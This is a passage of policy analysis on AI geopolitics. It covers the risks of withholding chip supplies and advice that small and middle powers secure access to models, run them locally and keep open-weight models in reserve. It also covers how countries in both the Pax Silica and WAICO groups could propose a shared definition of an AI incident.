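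Threatening to withhold supplies would be much riskier. A supplier acting alone would invite retaliation and lose sales, and the four main chip suppliers disagree too much about China to coordinate easily. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle powers to protect themselves instead by negotiating guaranteed access to models, running models on their own computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling capacity with neighbours. They do not think most countries can keep training their own frontier models, because the cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year.

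That strategy would make a cut-off less damaging but would not by itself bring the two powers together. Some participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would instead deepen the division into two camps. The camps are not yet fully separate. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Indonesia, a founder of WAICO, is a candidate for the second phase of Pax Silica's cargo project. Countries like these could propose the same definition of an AI incident in both groups, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss it as the other's idea.
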